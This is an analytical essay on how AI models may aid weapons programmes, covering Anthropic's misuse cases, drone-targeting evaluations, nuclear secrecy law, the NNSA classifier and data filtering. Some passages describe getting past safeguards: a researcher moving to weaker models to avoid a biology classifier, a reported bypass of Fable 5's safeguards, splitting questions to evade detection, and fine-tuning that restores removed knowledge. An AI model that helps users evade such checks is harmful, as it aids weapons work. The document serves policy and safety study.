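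A group that can build rockets but has no programmers could not do the software work at all without a model, so the model does more than save it time. Anthropic reports that the Yemeni team used Claude "in place of human software engineers", which could mean that the team had no engineers, or that it had a few and wanted them for other work. Outsiders would need to know which before they could judge how much difference Claude made.

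A project with fewer people also has fewer who might leak, defect or refuse. If a manager gives work to several copies of a model, keeping the project secret can do less of the harm to learning that Ouagrham-Gormley describes, at least for work done on a computer. But the AI company may be able to read the conversations, as Anthropic did in this case.

### Simulated drones

On the same day as the misuse report, Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which tests how well models write such software. In the main test, a model had to write and improve software that would fly a simulated drone into a vehicle. The test had nine levels of difficulty, with five trials per level and twelve launches per trial, for a total of 540 launches per model.

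| Model | Hits, all nine levels | Hits, easiest level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1.6% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.7% | 5% |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored nearly all its hits at the easiest level, where it hit in nine of 60 launches (15 per cent). No model succeeded consistently at the hardest levels.

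The number of launches makes the results look more precise than they are. The twelve launches in a trial use successive versions of the same program, so one good idea or bug can affect them all. Each model had only 45 separate trials, spread over nine levels. The gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is much harder to attribute to chance.

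Kimi K3 did better on a second task, in which the drone had to release a load over a target. At the easiest level, Kimi K3 succeeded on 83 per cent of flights, compared with 92 per cent for both Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview. At the hardest level, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 per cent, and no other model exceeded 7 per cent. Anthropic concludes that open-weight models are too close behind for the gap to provide safety. The company is not a neutral judge of Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, which it accuses in its misuse report of using Claude's answers without permission to train its own models. But the scores do not flatter Anthropic, because its own models proved the most useful to a drone maker.

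The simulated world was much simpler than a real one, and Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces hardware tests. It also argues that the scores are a minimum, because the models worked alone, without internet access or a person to study the results and suggest changes. Both points are fair, but the second concerns how well a model could do in the simulation and is little evidence of whether its software would work outside it. The Yemeni team also ran simulations, and its rocket still seems to have failed.

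The tests also do not measure uplift, as Anthropic acknowledges, because no engineers took part. A good engineer might easily beat Opus 5 or might take weeks to match it, and the model's value to a weapons programme depends a lot on which is true. Anthropic expects a shortage of materials to still hold back many of the groups that could use such software.

### Scientists working on viruses and toxins

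The people in the five biology cases were working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It published the cases on the grounds that such research could support a weapons programme, whatever the researchers intended.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The application described civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Claude later helped edit other documents from the same research, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the work had gone beyond a proposal.

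Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a deadly bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifier blocks this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic calls the help "primarily clerical". That seems to understate it, because the models also helped design studies and interpret results, although they may have done both badly.

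The classifier let much more through in the other three cases. One person used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. It included a central hypothesis, an experimental design and a statistical plan. The research was about weakening a virus, but its findings could also help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers, both in state-supported programmes, used Claude in computer-based work on venoms and toxins. They described mostly medical aims, such as new painkillers. One of them asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain substances vague in quarterly progress reports. A scientist might do that to hide a weapons project or to protect results from rivals.

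Anthropic explains that the classifier worked as intended in the two toxin cases. The company had built it to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. An expert designing a new compound asks about other things, and the compound may turn out to be a drug or a poison. No program can reliably determine from a technical conversation how the user intends to use the answer, so the company now favours trusted access for its strongest biological capabilities.

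Users themselves may not know that their work contributes to a weapons programme. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a classifier that could detect their intentions would not have flagged them. Anthropic adds that people who openly declare a wish to do harm are usually not very sophisticated, so a search for stated intent will mostly find the less capable ones.

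The outside experts who read the report before publication went further than Anthropic. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who called the cases chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, spoke of "bad actors". But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". The published evidence better supports Klein's reading. Weber knows the history of state programmes well and may be right about some of the institutions, but readers cannot check without knowing which ones they are.

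Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in what it calls adversarial states. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says its cases are not evidence that a biological threat aided by Claude is imminent. The scientists in these cases already had training and, in several cases, access to laboratories, so Claude mainly saved them time. A researcher who can draft a grant application in an hour instead of the usual weeks may apply for more grants, but a review panel still has to fund the work and someone still has to carry it out.

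### Questions about poisons and pathogens

On 25 July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT, in or after the summer of 2025, how to make poisons and biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that the story drew on current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, and on policy advisers and researchers. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

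Its systems blocked most of these requests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, but some users got detailed answers. Experts in biology and terrorism who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". A person with only high-school biology could have followed some of them, according to the Herald Corp account. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the story, describes one conversation in which a user received instructions about ricin, a highly toxic poison, and mentioned killing their parents.

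OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not inform the police, and no US law required it to. It told the *Journal* that it refers users to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible and real, that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and that it tests every model before release. A spokesperson said its protections had become "significantly stronger". If the exchange about ricin went as Mediafax describes, OpenAI's test for a credible danger was hard to meet, though the full conversation may have given reasons to think the user was joking or making up a story.

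The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also describes a disagreement inside OpenAI. It reports that the company flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in summer 2025 because the model could help people with little education create biological hazards. The company lowered the rating that autumn, though employees had kept finding troubling answers after the release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would hinder health researchers. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in its toxin cases, where a filter loose enough to allow medical research also allowed some work that worried the company.

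People ask chatbots about weapons and sometimes get good answers, but these reports contain much less evidence of what the answers enabled. Mediafax reports that people familiar with the conversations could not tell whether the users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbot. Experts judged the accuracy of the text, but the laboratory trial in Boston showed that a novice with a good adviser can still be far from a result. The practical difficulties that protect the public against an epidemic give much less protection against a poisoner, who may need only a small amount for a single victim.

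Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. He mentions a *New York Times* report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot how to adapt their motorcycles for jumping, practised a great deal, and then used the motorcycles in an attack. He writes that a decent book on off-road riding would probably have done as well. He may be right, but the fighters apparently asked the chatbot instead of finding such a book.

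### Who the records leave out

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies or from people who have worked for them. Anthropic published only a few extracts from prompts and code, so outsiders cannot check the rest, including who the users were and how much Claude helped them. The company estimated the help by reviewing past conversations, without a comparison group. It could see only what people typed into its own product, and some of them may have lied or boasted.

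The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it foiled Yemini effort to use its AI chatbot* notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public within months. Anthropic's report about threats it detected and stopped is good publicity for a company that markets itself on safety. The report's companion article on drones also argues for limiting China's supply of advanced chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Anthropic also disclosed that its product helped a missile team in Yemen and that its filter had passed work it now worries about. These admissions are among the more believable parts of the report, because a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to have volunteered them.

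John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told The Times of Israel that such companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Anthropic made such judgements when it decided which users looked like a threat, which ones to write about and what to leave out.

Companies are also more likely to find cases that involve skilled groups. A missile team that works with a model for months leaves far more records than someone who asks twenty questions about a poison. A model is likely to refuse a novice who asks openly for a known weapon, and refusals make poor case studies. If someone runs an open-weight model at home, the developer has no record of it. According to Mediafax, people put similar questions about biological weapons to Claude, Gemini and Grok, yet Anthropic's five biology cases include no such user. Anthropic's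 report is therefore weak evidence that novices are not seeking help with weapons from AI.

The recorded cases are better evidence about who makes progress. The people who fired a rocket, loaded code onto drone hardware or planned experiments with live viruses all had training and equipment before they used Claude. Neither Anthropic's report nor the accounts of the *Journal*'s story describe a beginner who ended up with a working weapon. A novice who got that far would probably also leave evidence outside the chat, such as suspicious purchases, an accident or a victim, and the police might find it even if the AI company had missed the conversation.

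## How secrecy law and government testing apply to AI models

When people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, no US law required OpenAI to tell the police. Nuclear weapons are a special case because the Atomic Energy Act forbids people to pass on certain information about them, whoever produced it. Zhang and Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton University, argue that the Act may cover what a language model writes and, in some cases, the model itself. If they are right, a company could break a secrecy law if its model gave an answer that the company had no way to recognise as secret.

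### When an answer could be Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe someone will use the data to do so. Receiving the data can also be a crime, so the user who asked for it might be liable too. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the Act. Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created. If a model trained only on public text worked out a secret part of a warhead's design, it would therefore have produced Restricted Data, as the Livermore physicists did in the 1960s.

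Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability for such an answer, even if every fact in it came from a public source. They also say the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs.

Their prediction about liability seems too confident. The editors of *The Progressive* had read Morland's article before they tried to publish it, but a developer doesn't read its model's answers before users do. The requirement that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy personally rule on privately produced information suits an occasional invention, but would hardly work for a program that answers millions of questions a day. The government could more easily seek an injunction requiring a company to block a whole subject. However, the order would have to describe the subject, and the *Progressive*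 case showed how much secret information a lawsuit can confirm.

### When the model itself could be secret

Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model might itself be Restricted Data if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from it, and that it would become Restricted Data as soon as training put the secrets there. Perhaps only the weights (the model's parameters) that hold the information would be secret. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and can filter secrets out of its outputs, only the outputs might count as Restricted Data, because users cannot remove the filter.

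This division makes practical sense but is hard to reconcile with the born-secret doctrine. The Livermore design was Restricted Data even when nobody outside could see it. By the same logic, a model on a company's servers would be Restricted Data if the company's engineers, most of whom have no clearance, could extract the secret by switching off the filter. The company could not easily surrender only the weights that hold the secret, because a model usually spreads what it has learned across many parameters that also serve other purposes. A strict reading would bring a whole commercial product under a law written mainly for documents and laboratories, so judges and officials would probably look for a way to avoid that reading.

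Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and test such models beforehand. They also want a process that small developers can use, since private conversations with officials may suit only a few large companies. The tests should cover agents that could reconstruct secrets with software tools. It is unclear when a series of ordinary calculations by such an agent becomes classified.

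### Intent and public warnings

Zhang and Henderson think the government could argue, as Judge Warren did about *The Progressive*, that a developer had "reason to believe" the information would cause harm because the information was harmful. The argument would be easier to make against a developer that had publicly warned of the danger. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to models that posed real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

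That would discourage developers from testing for nuclear risks and publishing their concerns, because doing so would supply evidence against them, while a developer that never tested could claim to be surprised. A court could avoid this by asking what the company knew about the particular information, rather than about the danger in general, and Warren's opinion would not prevent that.

### Whether states can regulate too

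Federal law sometimes bars states from regulating an entire subject, which lawyers call field pre-emption. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB-1047, a bill that would have held developers of the largest models liable for mass casualties from weapons made with their models' help. Zhang and Henderson argue that even if the bill had become law, the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden the parts about nuclear and radiological information, because they find no clause in the Act that preserves state powers over that information.

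The Supreme Court has still left states some room. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it allowed a jury to award damages under state law for plutonium contamination, although it had held the year before that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety. A state law that let victims sue might therefore survive, even though a law telling companies which nuclear facts to suppress would not. Neither kind of law would raise this problem for biology, which the Act does not cover.

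### Free speech and the missing ruling

American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, which means the government must show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is plainly a compelling interest, so a developer challenging a restriction would do better to argue that it also blocked ordinary physics, or that the model's answer added nothing to what a library holds. The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even when the advice consisted only of speech.

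Courts haven't settled whether a model's answers are speech. Judge Patel ruled in Bernstein's case that source code is speech, but a person had written that code to explain an idea, and nobody at an AI company composes a particular answer. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida made an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. She declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

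*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of ways to constrain dangerous AI, treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research itself, which Congress would have to authorize. Classification would restrict human researchers who publish under their own names, so the free-speech objection would be much stronger than it is to restricting chatbot answers.

No court appears to have applied the Atomic Energy Act to an AI model. Officials have little reason to seek a ruling, because people have usually complied when asked. Officials might also lose, since no appeals court has ruled on the born-secret doctrine.

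### Testing for secrets the company may not see

A developer that wants to obey the Act doesn't know which facts are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons and works against their spread, knows but can't tell people who lack clearances. Even a test question can reveal secret information, because a precise question shows what matters. The developer also has to protect its users' data, so it can't simply give their conversations to the NNSA.

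Anthropic and the NNSA began working on this problem in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it give dangerous answers, and later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

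After a year of such tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level Anthropic's team could read. The agency presumably had to choose the entries carefully, since a list can reveal which subjects matter even if each entry is harmless, as with the Livermore team's reading list.

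Anthropic's staff then turned the indicators into a classifier, without learning the secrets behind them. To test it without using customers' conversations, they took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless. They ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

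### How good the classifier is

In the preliminary test that Anthropic reported in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled the other 5.2 per cent of concerning conversations benign, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

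These figures also show roughly what the test contained. All the mistakes were missed concerning items, so if c is the share of items that were concerning,

0.052 × c = 0.038, which gives c ≈ 0.73.

Nearly three quarters of the test items were concerning, but Anthropic notes that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use. The overall accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier performs outside the test.

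The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the test had 300 items, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would make no false alarms on 80 of them about 45 per cent of the time. To use invented numbers, if users held a million conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 were concerning, a classifier with that error rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

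| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning conversations (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless conversations (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one in a hundred flags would be real. The true rate of false alarms may be much lower, but Anthropic did see some when it began running the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing them. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, had enough context to identify these conversations as harmless.

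The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a fair test of whether it works on prompts outside the set Anthropic used to refine it. It is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch a careful engineer in a state programme, who might split a project into questions that look like coursework. The engineer would need many conversations, giving the classifier many chances to flag one, but a style of question that gets past it once will probably get past it again.

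Anthropic said it would share its classifier approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out such a classifier.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The NNSA's tests with Anthropic began as a voluntary pilot. In October 2024 President Joe Biden tried to make such work routine. His *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) directed the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA, to seek to develop a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. The tests could use Restricted Data. The memorandum called for the department to be able to move commercial and open-weight models securely into its facilities and to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. The department would test models as received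 and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more dangerous.

The department also had to send the president a yearly report recommending any corrections needed, including steps to prevent disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The White House evidently thought the Act might matter for AI models, though the memorandum doesn't say that a model can be Restricted Data.

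For chemical and biological weapons, Biden's memorandum told the Commerce Department to pursue voluntary, unclassified tests before release, and to test at least two leading models within 180 days. Biden also asked for a plan and a pilot project for classified tests in those fields. The plan had to ensure that nobody mistook the tests for weapons development, a real concern because treaties ban these weapons altogether. He also told agencies to consider how AI affects declassification, because AI systems had already extracted information from redacted documents. A model might one day guess some of what reviewers blacked out in the Livermore files.

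Biden left office a month before the nuclear testing system was due. In June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called it outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Its public text contains no instruction to test models for nuclear risks. It tells the Secretary of Energy and others to form partnerships with willing companies, for the stated purpose of protecting American AI from theft and copying, and these may include joint red-teaming. A classified annex, due by early September, may contain further instructions.

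Trump had signed a separate executive order three days earlier. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a voluntary review of advanced models before release, with classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that developers will know little about the threshold that brings a model under the order. The NNSA's tests for nuclear risks raise the same problem. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), also a law firm, notes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release too, by agreement with developers, and focuses on cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The NNSA may still be testing models for nuclear risks, but no published order now requires it to.

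### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has no secrets to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

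Her argument holds for copying, since a model can't reproduce a document that wasn't in its training data. But the *Progressive* case concerned a writer who had no clearance and put public facts together. Models can do some of this too, as the experiment with the unnamed city showed in a much easier setting. Her premise is also questionable, because publication does not by itself declassify Restricted Data. Text that a developer collects from the internet may therefore contain Restricted Data that earlier writers worked out or leaked.

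A model could also help with nuclear work without revealing a secret. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that models trained on open scientific literature and technical manuals may guide less experienced staff through the steps of making a weapon. They think models may also advise on enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. If so, that help would matter more to most states than a bomb design, because producing the material is the larger job. They acknowledge the opposing view that states often struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, but expect general-purpose AI to be easier to adopt because many people already know how to use it.

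Allison and Herzog describe the contest between secret programmes and the people looking for them with an index,

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t),

where P is the ability to hide a programme at time t and D is the ability to detect one. They set P at 20 and D at 50 to begin with, so detectors lead by 30. P then rises along a smooth curve with commercial AI, while D jumps after crises such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. They chose the starting numbers to reflect the common view that detectors are ahead. The model can therefore show how the lead might disappear, but it can't show that it will.

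Khlaaf has a stronger case when she calls the exercise theatre, because the NNSA's findings are secret and outsiders can't tell whether Claude gave its testers anything useful. Even Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that if AI can reconstruct nuclear secrets for ordinary people, governments should concentrate on later steps in making a weapon. For a bomb, that mainly means monitoring fissile material.

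### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of the same model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that a private letter required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, used either model anywhere in the world. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

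The concern was about hacking. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that a partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found what the government called a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls of its kind.

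The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China, but Just Security considers a ban on every foreigner in the world unprecedented. If officials relied on the weapons provision, they stretched it far to cover software vulnerabilities, unless they had an undisclosed weapons concern.

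The department let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all restrictions on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on future releases, and "to inform the US government of any malicious activity", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

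The order shows that the government can get a leading model withdrawn almost at once without going to court. As a result, nobody tested whether the order was lawful. This approach works only if the company still controls the model. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that action after release will not always work, particularly with open-source models.

### Reporting users who ask about weapons

Lutnick's letter describes something close to a reporting duty, but it applies to one company, which agreed to it. As of early October 2026, no bill in Congress appears to require AI companies to report individual users who seek weapons information.

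The closest proposal is the AI Incident Reporting Act, by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers of the most advanced models would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The department could pass reports to the police and intelligence agencies. A company that found its model giving accurate instructions for a poison might have to report the failure, but the bill is about what models do, so the report might not mention the person who asked. A broader draft by two other House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also includes reporting duties for developers, according to PYMNTS.

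Other bills would have the government or approved experts examine models before harm occurs. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed federal testing of the most advanced systems, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

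In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design models to prevent known catastrophic risks. Okaz's *أمريكا تتحرك لمنع نماذج الـ«AI» من المساعدة في تطوير أسلحة نووية وبيولوجية*, citing Reuters, reports that some of them wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether models help with nuclear or biological weapons. Under the draft, the government could block an unsafe model, and its developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. This would settle by statute much of what Zhang and Henderson try to infer from the Atomic Energy Act. WLRN considered substantive action unlikely before the November elections.

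A duty to report users would be harder to write than these bills. US law already makes online companies report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but an illegal image is much easier to recognise than a dangerous question. If a company passed on every flag in the invented example above, more than 99 in 100 reports would concern harmless people, many of them students or readers of the news. Human reviewers could remove most of these reports, but they would have to read far more private conversations. If the law also forced companies to search for suspects, courts might treat the companies as agents of the state and apply the constitutional limits on police searches. A narrower duty, to report users who ask for a weapon and also state a wish to kill, would avoid many of these problems. It might have covered the ChatGPT user who reportedly asked about ricin and mentioned killing their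 parents, but it would miss anyone careful enough not to mention a motive.

### The 2026 meeting at Asilomar

On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, brought together more than 100 experts from universities, governments, the national laboratories and AI companies to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. They met at the conference centre where biologists had met in 1975, when the organisers kept weapons off the agenda.

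Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Several concern matters other than the spread of knowledge, such as keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control and protecting facilities from attack. In the most relevant one, they ask developers to assess new capabilities before release, consider whether they lower practical barriers to weapons, and support stronger oversight as risks grow. In another, they say that AI used to monitor nuclear and biological sites must not disclose sensitive information or help anyone evade detection. They also want governments to pair limits on access with efforts to reduce the reasons states and others seek such weapons.

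The conference's secretariat adopted the principles on the basis of the discussions, so they do not necessarily represent the views of everyone who attended, and they are not binding. The 1975 meeting produced a graded scale of precautions, which the NIH could attach to grants within about a year. The 2026 principles are too general to serve as grant conditions, and most leading AI companies do not depend on public grants.

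The companion article *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) makes the most concrete proposal, a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Herzog and colleagues reason that companies usually see a new capability first but need weapons experts to judge whether it is dangerous. Anthropic and the NNSA divided their work in much the same way, and needed more than a year to produce one classifier for one company's models. A forum with many companies, some of them foreign, could discuss published biology fairly freely, but the experts who knew the most about nuclear weapons would still be unable to share what they knew with most of the other members.

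## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of models or away from users

Even if companies and weapons experts agreed that a model had learned something dangerous, someone would still have to keep that knowledge from people who might misuse it. Suppose a laboratory measures how certain changes to an animal virus affect its spread, and publishes the results. A database stores them, a developer copies them into its training text, training spreads the information across a model's parameters, and the model draws on it to answer a question. Governments or companies can intervene at each step. An early restriction, such as closing the database, reduces the risks at later steps, but it also affects every scientist who needs the data, including those who never use AI.

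### Restricting biological data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into levels by risk and controlling access to the riskier data. It mainly addresses models that learn directly from biological data, such as Evo, and developers' growing practice of connecting these models to language models and agents.

Jaspreet Pannu said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to viral data, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Some developers already leave viral data out of training, but Pannu said they are guessing what to exclude because experts have not produced guidance on which data pose a real risk. Excluding the data also achieves less while they remain online, since someone else can use them to train the finished model further.

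It is too late to restrict data that people have been downloading for decades. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, would rather manage access to the very large datasets that laboratories will generate in the coming years. This seems more practical. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a National Academies report, well-curated biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Much of the data for training a model on a virus's more dangerous properties may therefore not exist yet, and whoever funds it can set conditions before anyone downloads it.

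Nobody knows how long restricting biological data would delay dangerous design tools. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* argues that restricting a narrow category could delay them meaningfully, but that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm it. Researchers could start by training two versions of a biological model, one with the restricted data and one without, and comparing what each can do. Yassif also considers it unresolved whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or much more. A narrow rule might miss data on animal viruses from which a model could learn much the same things, while a broad one would burden thousands of biologists whose work has nothing to do with pandemics.

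A sympathetic critic at the University of Virginia tested the proposal against a real emergency in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists posted the first genome of the new coronavirus on an open website on 11 January 2020, and within about two days American researchers had settled on the sequence for a vaccine. Registering with a name and an institution would have delayed them by minutes, but having a committee review each request might have delayed them by weeks. An emergency exemption would help, but officials would have to grant it before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was.

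Controls could also make some data easier to get. EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, points out that federal biological data sit in scattered repositories, and that AI models can now combine them in ways the system's designers did not plan for. This applies the compilation argument from the *Progressive* case to databases. EBRC proposes a federal system of tiered access, which it says "makes opening data safe". Approved scientists might then find data in one place instead of having to search for them across repositories.

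### Filtering the training text

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training text even if the material remains public. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several small language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text.

The researchers used another model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially hazardous biology. The stricter of their two filters removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. The looser filter used a small classifier to check the documents flagged in the final stage, and nearly half were cleared. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used in training.

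O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. A model can score 46 per cent on these by always picking the longest answer, not far below the about 50 per cent that their unfiltered model reached. They therefore dropped questions that models could guess from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

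The effect was also fairly durable. Anyone with a model's parameters can train it further, and several hundred steps or fewer were enough to bring back knowledge that earlier safeguards had suppressed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant biology text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much training, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good text to be the scarcer resource, because the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. If they are right, filtering will work better when the most dangerous data are also hard to obtain.

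A filtered model can still use dangerous text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked filtered models each one with and without the abstract. The models did well when they had the abstract. A model that can search the web may therefore find what its developer filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model probably offers little uplift, since the user could have searched too.

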